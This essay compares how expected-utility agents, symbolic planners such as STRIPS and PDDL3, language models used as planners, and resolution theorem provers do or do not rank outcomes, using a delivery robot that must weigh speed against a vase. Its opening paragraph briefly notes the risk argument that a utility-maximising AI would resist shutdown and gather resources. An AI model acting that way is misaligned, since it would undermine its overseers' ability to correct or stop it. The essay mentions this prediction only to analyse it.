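# Do AI Systems Need an Explicit Preference Ordering? Reinforcement-Learning Agents, Symbolic Planners and Theorem Provers Compared

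## What is a preference ordering, and what would it mean for a machine to have one?

A preference ordering is a relation that determines, for any two outcomes it covers, which is at least as good as the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), economists made it a basic notion of their subject in the early twentieth century, when Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that social scientists should keep to comparisons. Much of the writing on risks from advanced AI also uses preference orderings, modelling a very capable system as an expected-utility maximiser, an agent that gives every outcome a number and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average. Writers use this model to predict that such a system would resist shutdown, gather resources and sacrifice anything its numbers don't account for.

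Real machines may not fit the model. Symbolic planners and theorem provers choose their next step without ranking all the outcomes that might follow. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from numerical feedback, contain such a ranking. One well-known argument holds that competence pushes every system towards a single utility function anyway, because others could exploit gaps or cycles in its preferences. "Having a preference ordering" has at least three meanings, which need to be distinguished before anyone can judge that argument or the predictions.

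### A robot with four outcomes

Take a robot that carries a parcel from a storeroom to an office. The short corridor gets it there on time but runs past a vase on a stand, which the robot may knock over. The long corridor is safe and slow. Four outcomes matter:

- D: delivered promptly, vase intact
- L: delivered late, vase intact
- V: delivered promptly, vase broken
- N: not delivered

A ≽ B means "A is at least as good as B". Logicians usually start with this weak relation and use it to define strict preference and indifference. A is strictly better than B, written A ≻ B, when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. The agent is indifferent between them, written A ~ B, when A ≽ B and B ≽ A both hold.

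Such a relation is an ordering of the usual kind if it is complete and transitive. It is complete if, for every pair, A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both). It is transitive if A ≽ C whenever A ≽ B and B ≽ C. The ranking D ≻ L ≻ V ≻ N covers all six pairs of the four outcomes, three directly and three by transitivity.

Completeness can fail, and the failure is easy to confuse with indifference. Suppose the robot's designers have no way to weigh a half-hour delay (L) against a broken vase (V), so neither L ≽ V nor V ≽ L holds. Now add an outcome L⁺ that is better than L because the parcel arrives one minute sooner. If the robot were indifferent between L and V, transitivity would make L⁺ better than V too. But because L and V are unranked, L⁺ can be better than L and still be unranked against V.

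Gaps in a preference ordering have different causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes incompleteness with exactly one possible resolution, with several, and with none. The first kind typically arises because the agent has not yet thought or looked hard enough. The encyclopedia's example of the last kind is a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. The same entry notes that choosing does not require a complete ranking. Someone who picks from five objects and knows that she likes the first best need not rank the other four. This matters for machines, because a robot that can reliably bring about D could run for years without ranking L against V.

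Transitivity looks safer, though it too has critics. In a standard example, a row of 1,000 cups of coffee goes from no sugar to 999 grains, one grain at a time. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbours, so a drinker is indifferent between each cup and the next, yet she clearly prefers the first to the last. Finite precision alone could put the robot in the same position. If its software treats two arrival times as equal whenever they differ by a second or less, a chain of ties links a punctual delivery to one that is an hour late.

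### From a ranking to numbers

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that better outcomes get higher numbers. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preference relation is complete and transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out this result as the first step towards expected utility. If a robot has a gap between L and V, no single utility function can represent its preferences, because the two numbers would have to be either equal, which means indifference, or unequal, which means a preference for one.

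Numbers of this sort represent only the order of the outcomes. Scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 for D, L, V and N represent the robot's ranking, and so do 100, 3, 2 and 1. An order is enough to choose between outcomes that are certain, but not between risks such as the short corridor, which sometimes leads to D and sometimes to V.

Decision theorists call such an option a lottery, meaning a list of outcomes with a probability for each. The notation pA + (1−p)B stands for a lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s which preferences over lotteries an agent must have if its choices are to look like the maximisation of an average. They needed four axioms, which hold for all lotteries A, B and C:

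1. Completeness: A ≽ B or B ≽ A. Every pair of lotteries has a ranking.
2. Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. The ranking contains no cycles.
3. Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then there is a probability p for which pA + (1−p)C ~ B. Some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle option.
4. Independence: for every p above 0, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C. Mixing the same third option into both sides, in the same proportion, leaves their order alone.

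The theorem states that a preference relation over all the lotteries on a finite set of outcomes satisfies these four axioms if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to real numbers, such that

A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B),

where EU, the expected utility of a lottery, is the sum over its outcomes of probability times utility: EU(A) = Σ pᵢ·u(oᵢ). The function is unique up to a positive linear transformation. Anyone may multiply all the utilities by the same positive number and add a constant, and nothing else.

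### Working the numbers

The construction behind the theorem is short enough to carry out on the robot. Fix the ends of the scale by setting u(D) = 1 for the best outcome and u(N) = 0 for the worst. Continuity guarantees that some gamble between D and N is exactly as good as L. Suppose that the robot is indifferent between L and a lottery with a 0.8 chance of D and a 0.2 chance of N. Then

u(L) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

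Suppose likewise that V is as good as an even chance of D or N, so that u(V) = 0.5.

Now suppose the short corridor carries an even chance of D and V. V is as good as an even chance of D or N, so by independence the robot may replace V with that gamble. The short corridor is then equivalent to a 0.75 chance of D and a 0.25 chance of N, because the robot gets D half the time directly and another quarter of the time through the gamble. Late delivery is as good as a 0.8 chance of D, which is higher than 0.75, so the robot takes the long corridor. The formula gives the same value for the short corridor, 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Averaging is the right operation because substitution reduces every lottery to some chance of the best outcome against the worst, and the lottery's utility is defined as that chance.

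The choice depends on the probability q that the vase breaks. The short corridor has an expected utility of 1 − 0.5q, which exceeds 0.8 whenever q is below 0.4. A more careful robot, with a 10 per cent chance of knocking the vase over, would take the short corridor at an expected utility of 0.95.

Changing the numbers while keeping the order can also change the choice. With u(L) = 0.6 the ranking is still D, L, V, N, but the short corridor at even odds now has the higher expected utility, 0.75 against 0.6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives a similar example, in which a walker decides whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. With one set of utilities, taking it scores 5 and leaving it 4. With another set that ranks the outcomes identically, leaving it scores 4.4 and taking it 4. Rescaling all the utilities together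 does not change the choice. For example, multiplying the robot's original utilities by 10 and adding 5 gives L a score of 13 against 12.5 for the even lottery, so L is still preferred. The zero and unit of the scale are therefore arbitrary, and a utility of 0.8 in one robot is not comparable with 0.8 in another.

### What the axioms exclude

Each axiom rules out some way of choosing that a sensible engineer might want. Completeness rules out the designers' refusal to trade time against vases, and continuity rules out absolute constraints. For example, a robot might rank D above L above V but prefer L to every gamble between D and V, however small the chance of breakage. Continuity requires some probability p of D that makes the gamble as good as L. No such p exists for this robot, because at p = 1 the gamble is D, which is better, and at any lower p the robot prefers L. A finite penalty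 on V can't reproduce this rule either, because when breakage is unlikely enough, the expected penalty is smaller than the gain from arriving on time.

Defenders of continuity answer that people who claim to hold such rules do not follow them. Many people would say they would accept no risk of death for ten dollars, but they would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. A robot that followed its rule strictly would make every delivery late to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. This reply is a good argument against the rule as a description of people, but a weaker one against building a machine that follows it, since the designers may be willing to accept the delays.

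Independence has the most famous counterexample, which the economist Maurice Allais introduced in the early 1950s. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of the same people also prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. No utility function fits both choices. If the utility of nothing is set at zero, subtracting the common 66 per cent chance of $2,400 from both sides of the first comparison leaves 0.34·u($2,400) > 0.33·u($2,500). The second comparison implies the reverse inequality.

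A machine can violate independence more crudely. A robot might rank any plan with some chance of D equal to a plan that guarantees D, and above one that guarantees N. Because it prefers D to N, independence requires it to prefer a guaranteed D to an even gamble between D and N, but it ranks the two equally. The robot is therefore not an expected-utility maximiser, even though its ranking is complete and transitive.

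### Three ways to have a preference ordering

The theorem derives a function that represents an agent's preferences, but it doesn't describe what goes on inside the agent. Concluding that an agent has certain utilities because its choices can be represented that way requires a further, controversial premise, which philosophers call the Reality Condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Hampton, Zynda, and Meacham and Weisberg for the objection that being representable by a utility function is different from having one. The same choices also fit other descriptions, including some in which the agent's degrees of belief break the laws of probability and it fails to maximise expected utility.

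The point is concrete for machines because an engineer can inspect the program, though it can seem academic when applied to people. "Having a preference ordering" has three senses that need separate names.

A program's preferences are explicit when it stores a ranking and uses it to choose. They are implicit when no line of code contains a ranking but the learned parameters (numbers adjusted in training) encode one that helps produce the program's choices. They are as-if preferences when only an observer attributes a ranking to the program, because its behaviour fits one.

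Two robots can make the same choice even though only one of them stores utilities. The first holds the table of utilities given above, estimates the chance that the vase will break, computes the expected utility of each corridor and takes the corridor with the higher one. The second follows a single rule: if there is a vase in the short corridor, take the long one. When the chance of breakage is even, both always take the long corridor. An observer who assumes that both maximise expected utility, and that u(V) is 0.5, can conclude that u(L) is at least 0.75 for each of them. For the first robot, this correctly describes a number in its memory, and an engineer can make the robot switch corridors by changing that number from 0.8 to 0.7. The second robot stores no such number. It also keeps taking the long corridor when the chance of breakage falls to 1 per cent, whereas the first robot switches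 to the short one.

Explicit preferences can also fail to show in behaviour. If the first robot had a faulty camera that missed the vase, it would still store L above V, but it would break vases daily. Choices reveal preferences only in combination with beliefs, and this robot's beliefs about the vase would be wrong. An observer who saw only its choices and assumed the camera worked would infer that the robot puts little weight on keeping vases intact.

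Confusing the senses of preference does the most harm when the question is whether preferences are complete. Suppose a third robot stores a ranking with D at the top, N at the bottom and no entry for L against V. When it can reach only L and V, the program takes whichever comes first in the alphabet, so it always ends up with L. An observer who equates preference with choice will report that the robot prefers L to V and that its preferences are complete. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, if preferring is just choosing and the agent must choose something, its preferences are automatically complete. The robot therefore has complete preferences in the as-if sense but not in the explicit sense, because its stored ranking still doesn't compare L with V.

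In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. The proposal was influential, but most economists did not adopt it fully, and most philosophers and decision theorists now treat a preference as a judgement that explains a choice. On that view completeness is open to doubt. Many hold that rationality governs the judgements an agent makes but does not require one about every pair of options, although most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, add that it should be possible to fill the gaps without creating a contradiction. The distinction between preference and choice can also apply to a machine that makes no judgements in any rich sense, as long as something inside it ranks outcomes. If observers may look only at behaviour and may describe the outcomes however they like, some utility function will fit anything a machine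 does, so the as-if sense alone is a very weak requirement.

### Planners, provers and learning agents

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a given state to one that satisfies a goal formula, a logical condition that each state either meets or fails. For the delivery robot, the designers would write down where everything is at the start, what each action requires and changes, and a goal formula such as "the parcel is in the office and the vase is not broken". The planner returns a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, or reports that it has found none.

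A theorem prover is a program that searches for a formal derivation of a statement from axioms. It works only with formulas and rules for producing new formulas from old ones. Someone could still use it for the delivery by writing axioms that describe the building and asking for a proof that some series of moves brings the parcel to the office.

Planners and provers of this kind are examples of what the philosopher John Haugeland called "good old-fashioned AI", or GOFAI, in his 1985 book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea*. In an interview with Pagondiotis, in *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, Haugeland traced the approach to the early 1950s insight that computers can manipulate any symbols, not just calculate with numbers, once someone has specified the symbol structures, the operations on them and the conditions for each operation. Formal logic was the natural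 model because it has explicit rules and has long been associated with reasoning. By Haugeland's account, the approach dominated AI for about a quarter of a century and was already in decline when he coined the phrase, which is why he called it "old-fashioned". He thought it had failed as a route to general intelligence. Boden (2014), in *GOFAI*, warns against using "AI" to mean only this symbolic tradition, since the field also includes neural networks, evolutionary programming and work on robots.

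A reinforcement-learning agent follows a policy, a mapping from situations to actions. Its designers write a reward function, a rule that gives a number after each step, rather than the policy itself. A training procedure then adjusts the policy so that the total reward tends to rise. The delivery robot might receive a reward for handing over the parcel and a penalty for hitting the vase. Rewards can accumulate along the whole trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions. This matters here because D and L both end with the parcel in the office and the vase on its stand, so we can distinguish them only by their trajectories unless the description of the final state includes a clock.

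## How does a symbolic planner choose actions without ranking outcomes?

A symbolic planner needs a starting state, a set of actions and a goal formula, and none of these has to include a measure of how good an outcome is. One example is STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built around 1970 to plan for a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Planning researchers still describe actions much as STRIPS did.

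### STRIPS on the delivery robot

Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, represent a state of the world as a set of logical formulas called a world model. An operator describes an action in three parts. Its precondition is a formula that must follow from the current model before the action can happen. Its delete list contains the formulas that the action removes from the model, and its add list contains the ones it adds. The goal is also a formula, and the program stops when it reaches a model from which it can prove the goal.

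Suppose the delivery robot starts at its charging dock, with the parcel in the storeroom and the vase in one piece. The initial model M₀ contains ATR(dock), AT(parcel, storeroom) and INTACT(vase), where ATR gives the robot's own position. Three operators are enough:

| Operator | Precondition | Delete list | Add list |
|---|---|---|---|
| goto(m, n): drive empty from m to n | ATR(m) | ATR(m) | ATR(n) |
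| carry-short: take the parcel down the short corridor | ATR(storeroom) and AT(parcel, storeroom) | ATR(storeroom), AT(parcel, storeroom), INTACT(vase) | ATR(office), AT(parcel, office) |
| carry-long: take the parcel down the long corridor | ATR(storeroom) and AT(parcel, storeroom) | ATR(storeroom), AT(parcel, storeroom) | ATR(office), AT(parcel, office) |

INTACT(vase) is on the delete list of carry-short because Fikes and Nilsson use that list for anything that might no longer be true. After a trip down the short corridor, the model contains nothing about the vase's condition.

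Any fact an operator doesn't list stays as it was. This convention deals with the frame problem, which is how a program can work out which few facts an action changes and which it leaves alone. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), a technical note written before the program was complete, contrasts this convention with Cordell Green's earlier system, which planned by proving theorems. Green had to supply axioms stating which facts each action leaves unchanged, such as that boxes stay put when the robot drives across the room.

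The program could apply every possible operator to M₀, then to each of the results, until some model passed the test. Fikes and Nilsson expected that to produce far too large a tree, so they used means-ends analysis, a strategy from an earlier program called the General Problem Solver. The program looks for a difference between the current model and the goal, finds an operator that would reduce it, and makes that operator's precondition a new subgoal. For the robot, the search could go like this:

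1. The goal is AT(parcel, office). The program tries to prove it from M₀ and fails. The unfinished proof serves as the difference.
2. Both carry operators have AT(parcel, office) on their add lists. The program picks carry-short, which comes first, and adopts its precondition as a subgoal.
3. Half of that precondition already holds, since the parcel is in the storeroom. ATR(storeroom) is missing. The operator goto(m, storeroom) would supply it, and needs only ATR(m).
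4. ATR(m) follows from M₀ if m is the dock. The program applies goto(dock, storeroom), which gives a new model M₁ with the robot in the storeroom.
5. The precondition of carry-short now follows from M₁. Applying the operator gives M₂, which contains ATR(office) and AT(parcel, office).
6. The goal follows from M₂, so the program returns the plan goto(dock, storeroom), carry-short.

The program never compared the two corridors. The goal formula divides the four outcomes into D, L and V, which pass, and N, which fails. If carry-long had come first in the list, the robot would have taken the slow route, and that plan would also have passed the test.

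One task that Fikes and Nilsson gave STRIPS was to turn on a light switch too high for the robot to reach. STRIPS found a plan in which the robot goes to a box, needlessly climbs onto it and off again, pushes it to the switch, climbs on and turns on the light. Fikes and Nilsson call the solution "interesting but non-optimal" and attribute it to a search that tends to follow one path as deep as it will go.

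STRIPS numerically ranks the unfinished branches of its search, but it does not rank outcomes. An evaluation function decides which branch to extend next, using factors such as the number of goals remaining and the complexity of the difference. Most of these factors estimate how much work is left. One factor, the cost of the operators applied so far, slightly favours lower-cost plans, but the program still stops at the first plan that achieves the goal and never compares finished plans.

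### What a pass-or-fail test leaves open

A goal formula doesn't rank D above V, or a two-step plan above a six-step one. It also doesn't specify what to do when goals conflict. Suppose the designers tighten the goal to "delivered on time, with the vase intact". The long corridor is too slow, and the planner can't prove that the vase will stay intact if the robot takes the short one. No plan passes, so the planner reports failure and the robot stays at its dock. This outcome, N, is the worst of the four in the designers' ranking, even though the robot could have achieved L. The same happens when a single goal can't be achieved, because the planner rejects even a plan that nearly achieves it.

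Uncertainty is harder to handle because a STRIPS operator has one definite result. The natural extension is to pick the plan most likely to reach the goal. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, cite their earlier proof that this rule agrees with maximising expected utility only if utility takes just two values, a high one when the goal holds at the end and a low one when it doesn't.

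With the utilities in the previous section, the robot took the short corridor when the chance of breaking the vase was below 40 per cent and the long one when it was above. No goal formula over the four outcomes can reproduce that switch. If L satisfies the formula, the long corridor is certain to succeed, so the short one can't do better. If L doesn't satisfy it, the long corridor is certain to fail, so the short one can't do worse. Either way, the robot has no reason to change corridors as the chance of breaking the vase changes.

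### Goals as preferences, other things equal

In *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, Wellman and Doyle (1991) conclude from problems like these that goals are not a sufficient basis for choosing actions. They see the objectives of planning as preferences over results, and goals as a rough but computationally convenient approximation to those preferences. They then try to define goals in terms of preferences.

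Wellman and Doyle reject treating a goal as a utility function that gives 1 to every outcome that satisfies the goal and 0 to every outcome that doesn't, mainly because outcomes that satisfy a goal differ in other ways that matter. Their example is a hungry monkey with the goal of having bananas. The outcomes in which it has them vary in how long it took, how many bananas it got and whether it slipped on a peel. Many of these are worse for the monkey than many outcomes without bananas, but on the two-valued reading its behaviour would look perfectly rational. A delivery in which the robot smashes the vase, a window and itself would also get a 1. The two-valued reading covers only one goal at a time, so it doesn't explain how to trade one goal against another. It also represents a goal only as desirable, though adopting one usually means committing to pursue it as well.

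Their own definition uses the phrase "other things equal". Write an outcome as a pair (γ, b), where γ is the proposition in question and b describes everything else. Then γ is a goal if

(γ, b) ≽ (¬γ, b)

for every b that can occur both with γ and without it. "The vase is intact" is a goal for the robot if, between any two outcomes that differ only in the state of the vase, the one with the intact vase is at least as good. Nothing follows about outcomes that also differ in other respects.

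The robot could have three such goals: the parcel is delivered, the delivery is on time, and the vase is intact. Under these goals alone, one outcome ranks at least as high as another if it satisfies every goal that the other satisfies and everything outside the goals is the same. D ranks above L, V and N. L ranks above N, provided that the vase survives when the robot stays at home. L and V are unranked because only L keeps the vase intact and only V delivers on time. V and N are also unranked, because V delivers the parcel but only N keeps the vase intact. Ranking V above N on the grounds that delivery matters more than a vase would require information that the goals don't contain.

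Goals read this way give an incomplete preference ordering. Wellman and Doyle assume that the agent has a complete ordering and that its goals express only part of it, but their definition doesn't depend on that assumption. It compares only outcomes that differ in a single respect, so it makes equally good sense for designers who have no view on how vases compare with delays.

The definition also causes a problem for means-ends search, which breaks goals into parts. Wellman and Doyle show that when "A and B" is a goal, A need not be a goal by itself. Haddawy and Hanks give the example of a truck that has to be fuelled and loaded by 7 a.m., where doing only one is worth very little. A planner that pursues the parts separately does no harm if the whole plan succeeds, but if someone interrupts the plan, the partial result may be something nobody wanted.

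Utilities don't have these defects, but planning researchers kept using goals, mainly because a goal formula guides the search. In the second step of the robot's trace, the program found its operators by matching AT(parcel, office) against the add lists. Haddawy and Hanks describe the opposite extreme, a black-box preference relation that a planner can use only to check which of two complete outcomes is better. The planner would have to construct two whole plans, generate all their possible outcomes, discard the worse plan and start again, with no indication of how to repair the one it kept. Wellman and Doyle add that a goal makes it easy to know when to stop, since the program can check whether the goal holds without considering what other plans might have achieved. In the proceedings of the AI Planning Systems conferences of 1992, 1994 and 1996, Haddawy and Hanks found 67 papers with a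 planning algorithm and a clear definition of success, of which 55 used simple goal satisfaction.

### How orderings came into planning

The smallest addition is a cost for each action. A cost-optimal planner then returns a plan that reaches the goal with the lowest total cost. If carry-short costs 1 and carry-long costs 3, the robot always takes the short corridor. This planner has an explicit and complete ordering of the plans that reach the goal, with ties where costs are equal, but it doesn't rank plans that fail. Because the ordering applies to sequences of actions, a short trip can rank above a long one even if both end in the same state.

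Haddawy and Hanks wanted to keep the goal formula and still allow partial success. They mention a request for three library books, where two are better than none, and a deadline that the agent may miss slightly. In its simplest form, their utility for a whole course of events is a weighted sum,

U = k₁U₁ + … + kₙUₙ + kᵣUᵣ,

with one term for each goal and a last one for resources such as fuel. Each Uᵢ can take intermediate values and can depend on time. In one of their examples, a firm delivers tomatoes to a warehouse. Deliveries have their full value from 8 a.m. to noon and then lose value steadily until midnight.

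The model requires that the value of satisfying one goal to a given degree doesn't depend on how far the others are satisfied. Where that is false, as with the truck, the designers have to combine the dependent parts into a single goal. This independence lets the planner calculate an upper limit for each term separately, and from those a limit on the expected utility of a plan. The structure of the goals therefore still helps the search, even though the planner now maximises a utility function.

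Soft goals entered the field's standard language for writing problems, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), in the mid-2000s. Gerevini and Long developed PDDL3 for the fifth International Planning Competition and describe it in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (2006). It lets a designer label a condition as a preference. A plan that violates the preference is still valid but incurs a penalty, and a formula called the metric adds up the penalties. Conditions can refer to the whole trajectory, for instance that something is always true or becomes true within a certain time.

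For the delivery robot, a designer could write:

```
(preference delivered (at parcel office))
(preference on-time   (within 10 (at parcel office)))
(preference vase      (always (intact vase)))

(:metric minimize (+ (* 8 (is-violated delivered))
                     (* 2 (is-violated on-time))
                     (* 5 (is-violated vase))))
```

The term "is-violated" is 1 if the plan breaks the preference and 0 if it doesn't. D breaks no preferences and scores 0. L breaks only the deadline preference and scores 2, and V breaks only the vase preference and scores 5. N breaks both the delivery and deadline preferences and scores 10. Lower is better, so the metric ranks the outcomes D, L, V, N from best to worst. Subtracting a tenth of each score from 1 gives 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0, the same utilities as those of the expected-utility maximiser in the previous section. A planner that minimises this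 metric has explicit preferences in the full sense.

The planner still can't account for a 50 per cent risk to the vase if each action has a single definite result, so the designers have to decide whether carry-short breaks the vase. If they say it does, the planner compares 5 with 2 and takes the long corridor. If they say it doesn't, the planner compares 0 with 2 and takes the short one.

The weights also force a comparison that the designers may not have wanted to make. If they raise the penalty for lateness from 2 to 6, V ranks above L. Like any utility function, the metric can't leave the two unranked, so designers who have no way to compare them must invent one. Gerevini and Long acknowledge that a qualitative approach was possible, but say they chose simple numerical weights as a first attempt. The ordering is complete here because of the language in which the designers write the problem.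 PDDL3 also lets them avoid the comparison by making the vase a strict constraint. The planner then returns no plan if every plan breaks the vase, whereas with any finite penalty it might return one that does.

Net-benefit planning expresses the same idea in terms of gains. Each soft goal has a positive value, and a plan's utility is the total value of the soft goals it achieves minus the cost of its actions. Keyder and Geffner (2014) prove in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* that an ordinary planner with action costs can already handle such problems. Their method replaces each soft goal with a dummy goal that the planner must reach. After the real plan ends, the planner can either "collect" the soft goal, which costs nothing but requires the goal to be true, or "forgo" it, which requires the goal to be false and costs the soft goal's value.

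Suppose the robot values delivery at 8, punctuality at 2 and an intact vase at 5, and movement has no cost. Plan L achieves delivery and an intact vase, for a utility of 13. Its cost in the translated problem is 2, the value of the punctuality it forgoes. Plan V has a utility of 10 and a translated cost of 5. A plan's translated cost equals the total value of the soft goals (15) minus its utility, so the plan with the lowest translated cost is always the best original plan.

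The translation also worked well in practice. On problems from the 2008 planning competition, Keyder and Geffner found that an ordinary optimal planner solved 78 translated problems, while the winner of the competition's net-benefit track solved 71 of the originals. Among planners that don't guarantee an optimal plan, LAMA, running on translated problems, found the best or only plan in 97 of 110 cases, compared with 34 for the most successful planner built for soft goals.

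This result weakens the contrast between goal-directed programs and utility maximisers. A planner that receives only a goal formula and a list of action costs may in fact be maximising a utility function, and an engineer could tell only by looking at the costs in the problem file. But storing an ordering isn't enough to make a planner follow it. Keyder and Geffner discuss an earlier experiment in which a planner did badly on translated problems. They attribute this partly to uninformative cost estimates, which led it to plans that gave up every soft goal. A first-plan search like the one in STRIPS could also return such a plan, because it never compares finished plans.

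### Agents that keep to their plans

All these planners compare options once, before acting. A robot that repeated the comparison at every step would spend much of its time planning. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents avoid this by committing to plans. Such an agent has beliefs about the world, desires for certain states, and intentions, which are the plans it has adopted. It normally keeps an intention until it achieves the goal, finds that it can't, or loses the reason for pursuing it. It also screens out new options that would interfere with its current intentions.

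Suppose the robot has just started down the long corridor when a cleaner takes the vase away. A fresh comparison might favour turning back, but a committed robot keeps going. Another robot with the same beliefs and desires, still in the storeroom, would take the short corridor. The two robots rank outcomes identically, so to explain the difference an observer also has to know what each has already decided to do. Wellman and Doyle note that goals in most planning systems mix desire with intention. Their account covers only desire, and for intention they refer readers to Cohen and Levesque's 1990 paper *Intention is Choice with Commitment*.

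### Planners and language models

For several years researchers reported that large language models, neural networks trained on large amounts of text, couldn't reliably solve even simple planning problems. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp found that this had changed. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 planning competition and gave them to language models as PDDL files, without access to tools. Three classical planners attempted the same tasks, with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each. A separate program checked every plan the models produced. The researchers also ran a version in which random strings replaced all the meaningful names, which makes no difference to a classical planner.

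| System | Type | Tasks solved, normal names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | language model | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | classical planner | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | language model | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar | classical planner | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | language model | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | classical planner | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | language model | 157 | 93 |
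| GPT-4.1 | language model | 20 | 0 |

Results varied widely between domains. In Childsnack, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 tasks and the best planner solved 31, but in Rovers, Gemini solved 16 and LAMA solved 34. Random names didn't remove all help from memory, because the model's reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the domains, including Sokoban, from their structure. But in the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks with random names, so recall can't account for most of its success.

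The planners typically took seconds on one processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run. A language model also can't guarantee that its plan is valid or that it will find a plan whenever one exists. These tests were pass-or-fail, like the goal formula in STRIPS. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) argues that counts of solved tasks often obscure the quality of the plans. According to Corrêa and colleagues, classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan.

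In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested smaller open models, of up to 27 billion parameters, on 1,040 questions about planning problems. Larger models and longer reasoning gave better answers about which actions are possible and what each one changes. Neither helped much with questions about whether any sequence of actions could reach a given state, which a classical planner answers by search. These models are much weaker than the best in the table, so the result may not hold for stronger ones.

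Many researchers now combine language models with symbolic planners. In one method, a language model translates a request in ordinary language into PDDL, and a classical planner solves it. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that a method of this kind raised GPT-5-mini's average success on a planning benchmark from 76.6 to 91.6 per cent, while Gemini-3-flash scored about 97 per cent with or without it. *TESS* (2026) reports that most such methods still work only on small problems and struggle with many objects.

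Language models can also write parts of the planner. On a *leaderboard* for search heuristics written by language models, the best that GPT-5 produced let a simple planner solve 450 of 720 tasks. Seipp argues in the abstract of a talk at ICAPS's *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026) that using a language model as the planner is rarely the best choice and that it can build planners instead. In *Planning in the LLM Era*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) see the whole field moving towards generated planners that hardly need a language model once they are running.

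How the work is divided between the model and the planner affects where a preference ordering could come from. A model that writes only a heuristic influences how quickly the planner finds a plan, and sometimes which plan it finds first, but the designers still set the goal. A model that writes the problem file also writes the goal formula and any penalties. If someone asks for a parcel "quickly, and mind the vase", the model has to encode protecting the vase as either a strict constraint or a soft goal and, if it is a soft goal, set how many minutes of delay are acceptable to avoid breaking it. The planner then follows the model's ranking, which no person wrote down.

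## What, if anything, does a theorem prover prefer?

A planner's goal formula at least divides states of the world into those that satisfy it and those that don't. A theorem prover's test of success concerns only formulas: whether the program has derived the conjecture, the statement its user wants proved, from the axioms. Even so, provers contain several orderings, and engineers have used provers to steer robots.

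### A small refutation

Many automatic provers use resolution, a rule of inference that J. Alan Robinson published in 1965. It works on clauses, which are lists of literals joined by "or". A literal is a simple statement or the negation of one. When one clause contains a statement p and another contains its negation, ¬p, the rule combines whatever else the two clauses contain:

from p ∨ A and ¬p ∨ B, infer A ∨ B.

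If p ∨ A and ¬p ∨ B are both true, then A ∨ B is true, because A must be true when p is false and B must be true when p is true.

To prove a conjecture, the program adds its negation to the axioms and looks for a contradiction. The contradiction is the empty clause, written □, which results when the program resolves a clause containing only p with one containing only ¬p. Suppose the delivery robot takes one of its two corridors, and both lead to the office. The conjecture is that the parcel arrives.

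1. short ∨ long (the robot takes one corridor or the other)
2. ¬short ∨ arrives (if it takes the short corridor, the parcel arrives)
3. ¬long ∨ arrives (if it takes the long corridor, the parcel arrives)
4. ¬arrives (the negated conjecture)
5. ¬short (from 2 and 4)
6. ¬long (from 3 and 4)
7. long (from 1 and 5)
8. □ (from 6 and 7)

Clauses 1 to 4 can't all be true, so if the three axioms are true, the parcel arrives. Most real problems also contain variables, so the program looks for substitutions that make two literals match, such as replacing x with "office".

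### The main loop

A person can see which clauses to combine in an example this small. A saturation prover does it systematically, with one set of clauses that it has processed and another set that is waiting:

1. Pick a clause from the waiting set.
2. Draw every consequence that follows from it together with the processed clauses, and move it to the processed set.
3. Discard redundant clauses and add the remaining new ones to the waiting set.
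4. Stop if □ has appeared. Otherwise go back to step 1, unless the waiting set is empty or the time or memory has run out.

A clause is redundant if, for example, another clause implies it, so once the program has ¬short, it can delete ¬short ∨ arrives. If the waiting set empties without a contradiction, the conjecture doesn't follow from the axioms. Often the set never empties, because the axioms have infinitely many consequences.

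Suppose the program always picks the shortest waiting clause, and the oldest when there is a tie. It starts with ¬arrives and then short ∨ long, which yield nothing together. It next picks ¬short ∨ arrives, which yields ¬short and long ∨ arrives. From ¬short and short ∨ long it derives long, which makes both short ∨ long and long ∨ arrives redundant. It then picks ¬long ∨ arrives, which yields ¬long and arrives. Finally, resolving ¬long with long gives □. Another selection rule would have proved the same theorem but produced different clauses along the way, perhaps many more.

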